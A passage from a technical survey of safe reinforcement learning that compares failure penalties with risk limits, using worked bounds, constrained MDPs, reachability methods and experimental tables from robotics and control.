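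Even correct shaping can encourage failure while the agent is still learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a line of lava on a small grid. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the optimal choice. But early in training, agents with this potential died in lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping, and they learned no faster.

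A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. With a progress bonus that was not potential-based, no agent learned the task in any of 20 runs.

### A penalty large enough for the worst case

A penalty changes the optimal policy only if it outweighs everything the agent might gain by failing. Thomas and colleagues calculate a penalty that is large enough in deterministic environments. They assume that the agent fails within H steps of entering any state from which failure is unavoidable. The agent receives −C at every step in the failure state, and every other reward lies between r_min and r_max.

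The calculation compares the best possible unsafe path with the worst possible safe one. The unsafe path earns at most r_max for H steps and −C forever after:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1−γ)

The safe path earns at least r_min at every step, or r_min/(1−γ) in total. The safe path is better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table converts this into a single penalty, K = C/(1−γ), for H = 10 and two ranges of reward.

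| γ | Sufficient K, rewards from −1 to 0 | Sufficient K, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 111 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1,010 | 10 |

With rewards from −1 to 0, the required penalty is large at both ends of the range of γ. At γ = 0.5, a ten-step delay between the mistake and the failure shrinks the penalty to about a thousandth of its size, so it must be very large to affect the agent's choice. At γ = 0.999, the delay hardly matters, but the agent might receive −1 at every step forever by staying safe, a discounted total of −1,000, and the penalty must make failure worse than that. The required penalty is smallest, at 28.5, when γ = 10/11, where the effective horizon is 11 steps, one more than the time to failure.

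When rewards range from 0 to 1, the return from staying safe is never negative, and the required penalty falls toward 10 as γ rises. This limit is the most an agent could earn in ten steps once failure is unavoidable. At every γ, the two columns differ by 1/(1−γ), because adding 1 to each reward raises the value of survival by that amount.

The bound is sufficient but usually larger than necessary. It assumes that the doomed path gives the highest possible reward until failure and that the safe path gives the lowest possible reward forever, and few tasks contain both. Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the safe path gives a reward of −0.2 per step, while the doomed path gives 0 for ten steps before failure. Any penalty above 22 is then enough, whereas the bound is 111.

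An agent that has to learn how its world works can't be sure which actions are safe. Thomas and colleagues therefore also consider an agent whose model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action is worth at least r_min/(1−γ) by this measure, the agent's choice is safe. In unfamiliar situations the set may be so large that no action reaches that value, and then the agent's choice is not guaranteed to be safe.

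### When failure takes a long time

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result, also for worlds without randomness. If there is an upper limit T on the time from entering a doomed state to failure, some finite penalty K* exists such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy stays inside the viability kernel whenever it starts there. Such a policy also earns as much as any safe policy can. In continuous time, a sufficient penalty is

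K* = (Rτ − V_min) · exp(T/τ) − Rτ

where R is the highest reward in any doomed state, V_min is the lowest value of any viable state for an agent that acts safely, and τ is the time constant. Replacing V_min with the lowest possible reward multiplied by τ gives the continuous-time version of the bound that Thomas and colleagues derived. Using the actual V_min can lower the required penalty, but the designer has to know it.

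The factor exp(T/τ) grows very quickly as the time to failure, T, increases relative to the agent's horizon, τ. It is 2.7 when T equals τ, 148 when T is five times τ, and about 22,000 when T is ten times τ.

The robot on the shelf, which earns reward while it falls, illustrates this. The table shows how the penalty needed at τ = 1 grows if the fall lasts longer than the original one unit of time. The last column gives the penalty that would be enough if the designer applied it as soon as the robot left the shelf.

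| Duration of the fall | Penalty needed on hitting the ground | Penalty needed on leaving the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 295 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 43,900 | 2.0 |

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest doomed state rather than the failure itself, so that discounting does not shrink the penalty in the time between the two. A longer horizon also helps. With τ = 10, a fall of ten time units requires a penalty of only 28 on hitting the ground. But lengthening the horizon can backfire when safe behaviour brings negative rewards, as it does for this robot when the fall is short.

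Applying the full penalty earlier is not potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping could also penalize the agent at the edge, but only by the discounted value of the later penalty, which would leave the agent's choice unchanged.

The main difficulty is that the designer often doesn't know where the doomed states begin. For the car approaching a pedestrian, the boundary depends on speed, distance and braking strength. A penalty that begins too early can deter the agent from safe behaviour.

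*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) trains a classifier to estimate the chance that an action leads to failure. At every step, λ times this estimate is subtracted from the agent's reward. The paper derives a sufficient λ by assuming that the estimated risk rises linearly on the way to failure. Suppose the path lasts 20 steps, the risk starts at zero, rewards span a range of 1 and γ is 0.9. Counting only the penalties incurred once the risk exceeds one half, λ has to be above 7.7. By the same reasoning, a single penalty at the moment of failure would have to be above 72. The calculation compares safe and unsafe paths of equal length, so it leaves out any rewards or losses after the failure.

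### How the other rewards affect the penalty

The required penalty also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that fires a thruster to adjust its distance from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They use one-second steps and γ = 0.6, which gives an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps.

If the satellite receives a reward of 1 for resting at its target position and no reward elsewhere, any penalty above zero makes the optimal policy safe. The satellite can reach the target from every viable state and stay there only by avoiding failure.

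Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is close to the target distance, whatever its speed. A satellite moving too fast to avoid failure can then collect rewards as it passes through. The penalty needed is 111, more than a hundred times the reward it has to outweigh, because the penalty comes later and is discounted more. At γ = 0.6, a delay of nine steps shrinks a penalty by a factor of about 100.

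A third version has no positive rewards. It subtracts 1 when the satellite moves fast and a further amount when it uses the thruster. This version requires a failure penalty of 136, because some viable satellites can avoid failure only by moving fast or firing the thruster hard, and a short-sighted agent may prefer to fail if it loses less reward on the way.

Both problems arise because positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in viable ones can raise the required penalty. Rewards with the opposite signs never raise it and may lower it.

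### When an unsafe action only might lead to failure

In a world with chance events, a risky action often turns out well, so the agent weighs the penalty by the probability of failure. Rearranging the machine's break-even condition gives the smallest penalty that makes normal speed optimal:

K = g/(γp) − r/(1−γ)

If the result is negative, the lost future reward is enough and no penalty is needed. The table uses r = 1 and g = 1.

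| Chance of breaking per fast step, p | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 212 | 102 |
| 0.0005 | 2,212 | 1,920 |

The penalty needed to deter a risky action grows without limit as the action's probability of failure, p, approaches zero, so no finite penalty rules out every risky action in every environment. To guarantee that the agent avoids certain actions, a designer has to know a minimum probability of failure for those actions.

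Thomas and colleagues sketch a bound of this kind but do not test it. Suppose the agent always has a safe action that never leads to failure, while every unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q. For rewards between −1 and 0, their calculation shows that a single penalty is large enough if

K > 1 / [(1−γ) · q · γᴴ]

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is 111 for q = 1, as before. It rises to about 1,100 for q = 0.1 and 11,000 for q = 0.01.

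If even the safest action can lead to failure, the penalty lowers the value of both options, and only the difference in risk deters the agent from the unsafe one. With q = 0.1, a 5% risk from the safest action raises the sufficient penalty from about 1,100 to about 2,350. At a risk of about 9%, the calculation gives no finite answer, because ten steps of discounting reduce the weight of the unsafe action's 10% risk to about 9%, while the safest action's risk is not discounted, since its failure could come immediately.

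In a finite problem, a large enough penalty exists even if the designer can't calculate it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) proves this for undiscounted tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal at low cost. Above some finite penalty for dead ends, the agent first maximises its chance of reaching the goal and considers cost only when choosing between equally reliable policies. A smaller penalty can fail. Suppose a sure route has a cost of 5, while a short cut has a cost of 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of 4, the short cut has an average cost of 3, so the agent takes it. The penalty has to be above 8 for the agent to prefer the sure route.

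Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for such a penalty, also without discounting. They replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with a value below

(R_min − R_max) · D/C

or below R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish the task from any state, counting only policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. Equally safe policies have to be left out of this comparison, or C would be zero in most tasks.

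The diameter in this formula corresponds to the effective horizon in a discounted task. The diameter times the range of rewards is an upper bound on how much one policy can gain over another. Dividing by C accounts for the fact that the two policies may differ only slightly in risk.

The paper's example is a short chain of states in which each step gives a reward of −1. Without randomness, the agent can reach the goal in two steps and the unsafe state in one. The formula gives a threshold of −2, so any penalty above 2 makes the agent walk to the goal. If each action at the first step has a 45% chance of having the opposite effect, C falls from 1 to 0.1, so the required penalty is ten times as large.

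Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe their threshold as exact and state that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. This cannot be true for every reward function. In the chain without randomness, a reward of 10 for reaching the goal makes the agent walk there with no extra penalty, although the formula then gives a threshold of −22. The result is more useful as a guarantee that covers the worst arrangement of rewards within the given range. Calculating D and C requires detailed knowledge of the environment, so the paper's learning algorithm uses the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates instead.

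A penalty also gives the designer little control over the level of risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a path planner that minimises expected cost, with failure penalties of 1, 10 and 100. With a penalty of 1, the planned path went straight through an obstacle, making failure certain, because the detour cost more than the penalty. Even at a fixed penalty, the probability of failure varied widely with the position of the obstacle. A designer who can tolerate a specific risk, such as 1%, may do better to set that limit directly.

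### Agents that are rewarded for randomness

Many modern algorithms help the agent explore by adding a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, multiplied by a temperature α. An optimal policy for this objective gives every action some probability, including actions that lead to failure. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that, as a result, no finite penalty can make such a policy completely safe.

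The paper proves two weaker guarantees for deterministic environments, where an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. For any small δ, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action at or below δ in every viable state. Above some finite penalty, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is completely safe. Designers often run the policy this way after training.

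The required penalty grows with the temperature α. If the agent has one safe and one unsafe action, it chooses the unsafe one with a probability below 0.1% only if that action's value is at least 6.9α lower. Raising α from 1 to 10 raises the necessary gap from 6.9 to 69. Even with that gap, an agent that takes an unsafe action with a probability of 0.1% at every step has a 63% chance of taking one at least once in 1,000 steps.

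The bonus also tends to keep the agent away from the edge of the viability kernel, which leaves more room for error. Fewer actions are safe near the edge, so an agent that avoids failure cannot vary its behaviour as much there.

In one experiment, agents used a motor to balance a pendulum. They earned more reward for leaning it towards 40 degrees, an angle the motor was too weak to hold, and received a penalty of 90 if it tipped beyond 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. But high temperatures can also make agents too cautious. In a test with a simulated hopping robot and a penalty of 500, some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

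### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

In a deterministic environment, an exact optimal policy does not change once the penalty is large enough, because the agent never incurs it. Massiani and colleagues prove that the values of viable states then do not depend on the penalty. An excessive penalty therefore seems harmless, so the exact threshold would not matter.

Trained agents usually estimate values with a neural network, which generalises from each state to similar ones. A penalty of 40,000 for one state can therefore distort the estimates for safe states nearby, where the agent may need to distinguish between values of 10 and 11. Massiani et al. warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the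 values. Thomas et al. and Nangue Tasse et al. also report slower learning with larger penalties.

Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of incurring a penalty of 100,000. The expected penalty is 10, but its standard deviation is about 1,000. The agent would need about a million trials to estimate the average penalty to within 1, and it would see no penalty during most short stretches of training.

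If some risk is unavoidable, a large penalty can make even a perfect agent too cautious. Suppose the machine has a background hazard of 0.1% per step while it runs at normal speed, but is safe when idle. At γ = 0.99, a penalty above about 1,010 makes it optimal never to start the machine, since the expected penalty at each step exceeds the reward of 1. The bound for ruling out an unsafe action with q = 0.1 is higher than this, so a penalty that meets it would also keep the machine idle.

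A larger penalty also has no effect on an agent that cannot lose more than its budget, like the assistant in the survival bandit. The calculations above assume that the agent bears the full penalty.

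## How does a limit on failure differ from a price on it?

A failure penalty works like a price, so the agent will still risk failure if the extra reward is large enough. A designer can instead set a limit on risk and let the agent maximise reward within it. Every limit has a matching penalty, but unless the limit is zero, that penalty usually doesn't determine how much risk the agent takes.

### The constrained MDP and its price

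In a constrained MDP, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost at each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with reward shaping, which combines everything into one number. For an absorbing failure state, the simplest cost is 1 on entering the state and 0 otherwise. If V(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π and C(π) is its expected discounted cost, the problem is to

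maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ω

where ω is the risk budget. The agent can fail only once, so C(π) is the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. A convenient name for it is discounted risk.

The standard way to solve such a problem uses the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, K) = V(π) − K · [C(π) − ω]

For a fixed K, the term Kω is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one an ordinary agent with a failure penalty of K would choose. Many algorithms search for the right K by repeatedly improving the policy at the current K, then raising K if the risk exceeds the limit and lowering K if the risk is below it.

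A theorem called strong duality supports this method. It guarantees that, with the right penalty for failure, at least one optimal policy for the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem. Massiani and colleagues point out that other policies can also be optimal under that penalty but break the limit.

### A budget of zero and a budget above zero

With a budget of zero, this difficulty disappears. The agent must never leave the viability kernel, so the designer can delete every action that might take it outside and solve what remains as an ordinary MDP. This rules out high speed for the machine and, for the car, any acceleration that would leave too little distance to stop. In the remaining problem, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state in the kernel. In a deterministic environment with a bounded time to failure, a large enough finite penalty has the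 same effect.

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show what changes when the budget is positive. An agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget is 0.01. If the agent chooses only once and takes the reward with probability θ, its expected reward is θ and its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best policy within the budget is θ = 0.1. If it could choose again at every step, the best probability would be about 0.091.

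With a penalty K instead of a limit, the agent maximises

θ(1 − 0.1K)

If K is below 10, the agent always takes the reward and fails, incurring ten times the permitted discounted risk. If K is above 10, it never takes the reward and leaves the budget unused. If K is exactly 10, the total is zero for every value of θ. Strong duality gives 10 as the correct penalty, but an algorithm that solves the penalised problem with it could return certain failure, complete safety or anything in between. The correct penalty is also 10 for any other budget between 0 and 0.1, so it doesn't specify how much risk the designer permits.

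The machine behaves in the same way. At γ = 0.9, always running at high speed adds 3.8 to the expected return and has a discounted risk of 0.31, so the agent switches to always running at normal speed when the penalty for failure reaches 3.8/0.31, or about 12.2. No penalty makes a discounted risk of 0.1 the unique best choice. To use a limit of 0.1 fully, the agent could choose at random once at the start, with a 32% probability of always running at high speed and otherwise always running at normal speed.

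An algorithm that keeps adjusting the price on failure can therefore swing between too much risk and none. The average of all the policies it tries may stay within the limit even if the last one does not.

### When the rewards or the discount factor change

A price on failure is measured in units of reward, while a limit on the probability of failure has no units. Suppose a designer allows the machine a 20% chance of ever breaking. At γ = 0.9, early gains are worth more than later ones, so the agent should take its risks at the beginning. Four fast steps carry an 18.5% chance of a breakdown, and five carry 22.6%. The best plan, worth 11.9, is to run fast for four steps, run fast on the fifth with probability 36%, and then run at normal speed forever.

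The table compares this limit with a fixed penalty of 15. The starting case has γ = 0.9, r = 1, g = 1 and p = 0.05, and each later row changes one thing.

| Case | Penalty needed for normal speed | Behaviour with a penalty of 15 | Behaviour with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12.2 | Always normal speed | Fast for 4 steps, sometimes 5, then normal |
| All rewards doubled | 24.4 | Always high speed | Same plan |
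| γ lowered to 0.8 | 20 | Always high speed | Same plan |
| p lowered to 0.01 | 101 | Always high speed | Fast for 22 steps, sometimes 23, then normal |
| γ raised to 0.99 | None | Always normal speed | Always normal speed |

With the penalty, doubling the rewards raises the chance that the machine eventually breaks from zero to 100%, whereas the limit keeps that chance at or below 20%. Rewards and patience still affect how the agent uses this budget. At γ = 0.99 it uses none of it, because the future rewards it would lose already outweigh the gain. However, the agent must know p to respect the limit.

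The plan has to change over time, because running fast with any fixed positive probability per step eventually breaks the machine.

### Over what horizon does failure count?

The 20% limit applies to the probability of ever breaking, but the standard constrained MDP limits discounted risk, which can be much lower. If an agent faces a hazard of 0.001 per step, its discounted risk is

0.001γ / [1 − 0.999γ]

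| γ | Effective horizon | Discounted risk | Chance of failing eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 91% | 100% |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to fail eventually can have a discounted risk of 9% and so satisfy a 10% limit. The 9% is the probability that the agent fails before a random stopping time, which arrives with probability 1−γ after each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves the equivalent statement that a limit on discounted risk is a limit on the chance of failure averaged over runs of every length, with shorter runs given more weight.

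A limit on discounted risk therefore gives too little weight to late failures, just as a discounted penalty does. At γ = 0.9, a 1% limit permits an action that is certain to crack the bearing and stop the machine 50 steps later, because its discounted risk is only 0.5%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) avoids this problem by discounting rewards but not failures. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) develops the idea by giving a run a score of 1 if it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected score is exactly the probability of ever failing.

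Their motivating example is a chemical plant that might explode. The reward measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to combine yield and the harm from an explosion in one number when human lives are at stake. A large penalty would usually make the agent avoid explosions, but the designer would not know how likely an explosion still was. They applied their method to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The agent had to keep the outflow steady while keeping the probability that the tank's level or concentrations left their permitted ranges below a set limit.

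*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also maximises discounted reward under a bound on the probability of failure, because a high expected reward can hide a rare but very damaging event. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists applications in which the failure is a patient's death in intensive care, an investor's bankruptcy or the breakdown of a production line.

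The combination makes the mathematics harder. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the best policy may be random, change over time and depend on where the agent starts. They therefore search heuristically for a good policy without these properties. In some problems no best policy exists. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves this for an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimise its discounted cost. Suppose delivering a parcel has a cost of 1 and waiting has a cost of 0. If the agent waits n steps before delivering, its discounted cost is γⁿ. Waiting one more step always lowers the cost, but an agent that waits forever never delivers the parcel.

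### Planning with dead ends

Planning researchers face a similar choice when an agent has to reach a goal at low cost but may enter a dead end. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, distinguishes failures that have a price from those that do not. A traveller who misses a concert loses at most the value of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be sensible. The paper treats a climber's death on Mount Everest as infinitely costly.

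If failure has a finite price K that is charged only in dead ends, a state from which the agent might still reach the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose K is 100 and the only action in a state costs 10.1 and leads to a dead end 90% of the time and to the goal otherwise. The expected cost is 10.1 + 90 = 100.1, which is more than K. Raising K does not help if the action's cost rises with it. The paper therefore lets the agent give up in any state at a cost of K. No state then has an expected cost above K, and standard planning algorithms can solve the problem.

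If the penalty is infinite and no policy is completely safe, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. The paper instead ranks policies first by their probability of success and then by their average cost over successful runs. A large enough finite penalty produces the same ordering.

The algorithm computes the highest achievable success probability P*(s) for every state and discards actions that don't achieve it. It then multiplies the probability of each move from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s), which gives the probability of that move in runs that reach the goal. This removes the dead ends and leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem.

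With a finite penalty, the agent may be indifferent between very different risks. At a penalty of 4, the short cut in the earlier example, which led to a dead end half the time, had an average cost of 3. If the sure route also costs 3, as in the paper's version, the planner could return a policy that always succeeds or one that fails half the time. In the paper's tests on standard planning problems, a penalty of 500 always produced the same policy as the ordered criterion, and the computation was at least ten times faster. The paper gives no general method for choosing the penalty.

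Putting success first can also make the agent too cautious. If one route succeeds 99.9% of the time at a cost of 1,000 and another succeeds 99.8% of the time at a cost of 10, the agent must take the first. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, therefore allows any plan whose probability of failure is at most ε, and minimises cost among those plans. The solution is to choose randomly among deterministic plans, as it is for the machine.

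Otsubo replaces the true probability of failure with a discounted estimate that is easier to compute. The estimate adds 1−γ, discounted in the usual way, for every step on which the agent has not yet reached the goal. A plan that is certain to arrive after 30 steps gets an estimated failure probability of 26% at γ = 0.99 and 3% at γ = 0.999, so a 5% limit would exclude it at γ = 0.99. Discounting late failures underestimates risk, but this estimate discounts late arrivals instead, so it is never below the true probability. Any plan whose estimate is within the limit is therefore safe enough, and the estimate approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1.

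### Safety values with their own discount factor

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, keeps safety apart from reward in a different way. It uses a safety signal ℓ(s) that is positive if the state violates a safety requirement and negative otherwise. For a robot near a wall, the signal could be minus the distance to the wall. The safety value of a state is the worst signal that will ever occur from there on, and it satisfies

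V(s) = max{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state. A value of zero or below means that the agent stays safe forever. Because the equation contains a maximum instead of a sum, good moments cannot compensate for a bad one. If the agent chooses its actions to minimise this value, the states with a value of zero or below make up the viability kernel.

The equation does not determine the values uniquely, which makes them hard to learn. If a robot stands still in a place where the signal is always −1, the correct value is −1. But a value of 5 also satisfies the equation, since the maximum of −1 and 5 is 5. An algorithm that starts with this estimate would never correct it. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor:

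V(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ · max{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }

Repeated updates now reduce an initial estimate of 5 to the correct value of −1. We can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1−γ it ends immediately, and only the current signal counts.

Discounting can also make a doomed state look safe. Suppose the signal is −1 until a violation d steps from now and +1 from then on. The discounted value is 2γᵈ − 1, and the equation classifies the state as unsafe only if this is positive, which requires γᵈ to be above one half. It therefore misses violations 69 or more steps away at γ = 0.99, and 693 or more steps away at γ = 0.999. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but learning becomes slower. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the original problem,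 and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define a safety value that is a probability. It has its own discount factor, γ_safe, separate from the one for rewards:

safety value = (1−γ_safe) · Σ γ_safeᵗ · P(no violation up to step t)

They prove that this equals the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, and that it approaches the probability of staying safe forever as γ_safe approaches 1. With a hazard of 0.001 per step, the safety value is 91% at γ_safe = 0.99 and 9% at γ_safe = 0.9999. A designer can therefore keep γ = 0.99 for rewards and set γ_safe closer to 1 so that the agent accounts for failures thousands of steps away.

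### Looking further ahead with λ-reachability

In most methods for learning safety values, each update uses only the next state. If a robot falls 100 steps after it stumbles, information about the fall has to pass back through the estimates one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a random number of steps for each update and uses the worst signal observed over those steps. The parameter λ is the probability of looking one step further, so the average look-ahead is 1/(1−λ) steps, or 100 steps at λ = 0.99.

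The update also includes the current estimate for the state reached after n steps, but only with probability δⁿ. If δ is below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution. As λ approaches 1, that solution approaches the true, undiscounted safety value. In Fisac's version, γ controls both stability and accuracy, and improving one harms the other. Chen and colleagues use δ for stability and λ for accuracy.

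They tested the method on a humanoid robot with 37 joints, first in simulation and then with recordings from a real robot as people pushed it or threw balls at it. The comparison method used Fisac's equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The table shows how early each method predicted a violation, as a share of the longest possible warning, and how many states it misclassified as safe that led to a violation.

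| Test | Warning time, one-step method | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Missed states, one-step method | Missed states, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 22% | 99.98% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Balance on flat ground, real | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Avoiding obstacles, real | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

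In simulation, setting λ to zero gave almost the same poor results as the comparison method, which suggests that the slow spread of information between states caused most of the errors, rather than the discounting itself. Stability and accuracy are also less separate in practice than in theory. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of missed states on flat ground from 0.2% to 18%.

A longer look-ahead was not always better on the real robot. For balance, λ = 0.5, which gives an average look-ahead of two steps, produced slightly earlier warnings and missed slightly fewer states than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors made the robot's distant future hard to predict, and they recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time before a failure. Their method predicts whether a given policy will fail but does not yet choose safer actions.

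### Objections to limits

A limit can be impossible to meet. With a background hazard, for example, no policy can keep the machine's chance of eventual failure below 100%. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that a limit may rule out every policy. The designer can instead limit failures over a fixed period, or minimise risk first and maximise reward second. A penalty always leaves the agent with some best policy, but that policy may be poor, such as never starting the machine. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when some risk is unavoidable, and suggest a limit on risk for such cases.

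Another objection is that the size of the budget is arbitrary. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) argues that safety thresholds need careful tuning and that a badly chosen one leads to a poor policy. Its method has no threshold. It estimates the discounted risk of each action, shrinks positive rewards in proportion to that risk and adds a penalty for failure. In seven simulated robot tasks, it had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher rewards. But the designer still has to set the agent's "aggressiveness", which determines how strongly it favours reward over safety.

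A limit is easier to check than a penalty. A designer who permits a 1% chance of failure can compare it with the failure rate in tests or the accident rate of human operators. The designer can also calculate the penalty that a limit implies. In the example from Massiani and colleagues, raising the limit from 0.010 to 0.011 increases the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.11, so the implied penalty for failure is 10. If failure would do far more harm than losing 10 units of reward, the limit is too high.

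A limit on expected cost can also hide rare disasters. A 1% chance of damage of 100 has the same expected cost as certain damage of 1. This matters less for an absorbing failure state with a cost of 1, because the expected undiscounted cost is then the probability of failure. But an average over starting states can still hide a serious risk. If 90% of runs start where failure is impossible and 10% start where the agent fails 10% of the time, the overall risk is 1%. Geibel and Wysotzki address this by applying the limit separately to every starting state of interest.

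Li and colleagues go further and require a high safety value for every action. If the agent proposes an action whose value is too low, a second policy, trained only for safety, supplies a different one. They tested this on a simulated running robot that had to obey a speed limit while adapting to new tasks, such as running backwards or matching a target speed. A standard method with a limit on expected cost reduced violations, but not to near zero. Their method kept violations near zero and earned competitive rewards, although the results come from only three training runs per method.

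Algorithms also often fail to enforce the limits they are given. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-rotor drone to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 flights.

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Average distance from the intended path |
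|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Limit on expected cost, with an adjusted price | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Limit on expected cost, applied to each policy update | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Hard limit on every action | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty was much safer than either method with a limit on expected cost. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which penalties also outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained MDPs. These results are consistent with the theory, because the drone could avoid the ceiling completely. A large enough penalty can work well when the target is zero risk, and the difficulties with penalties arise when the designer wants to permit some risk.

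The hard limit in the last row keeps the drone inside an approximation of the viability kernel. Yun and colleagues first train a backup policy that returns the drone to a small region they have proved safe. At every step, the controller adjusts the proposed action so that the backup policy could still return the drone to that region in time. When they removed this adjustment after training, none of the flights stayed below the ceiling. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the drone moves, which an agent that learns only by trial and error does not have.

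## Do agents that learn by trial and error become as cautious as the theory says?

The results so far mostly describe agents that already know the risks and the value of every state. A learning agent has to estimate both from experience, and its estimates can make it too bold or too careful. Frequent failures do not prove that learning went wrong, because the optimal policy may also accept some risk. But an agent that fails more often than another and also collects less reward under the same reward function has not learned the optimal policy. If it collects more reward, the extra risk may be worth taking.

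### Adding the lost future by hand

Simulated walking tasks usually end when the robot falls, which cuts off its rewards. How strongly this deters falling depends on how much reward the robot gets while upright. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which simulates animal bodies, a running task gives a reward of 1 for moving at exactly the target speed, shrinking to 0 at a standstill. At γ = 0.99, a fall therefore forfeits a continuation value of about 100 for a body that runs perfectly, but almost nothing for one that has not yet learned to move.

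Many designers fill this gap with an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step before a fall. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives a simulated rat 0.2 per step on top of its rewards for matching a target speed. The episode ends if the rat's trunk or upper limbs touch the ground, or if its body tilts by more than 45 degrees. In *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion to teach robots to move, the constant is also meant to keep the total reward positive. Otherwise, with deductions for unwanted movements, a robot could score better by ending the episode early. Outside walking, *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a robotic hand a constant bonus for as long as it holds on to a cube.

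An alive bonus, like any constant added to the rewards before failure, acts as a failure penalty that grows with γ. In a task without a time limit, a bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999.

Tasks also differ in the reward they give on the failing step itself. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, document this for three simulated robots:

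- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, receives −1.
- Go1, a four-legged robot, receives 0.
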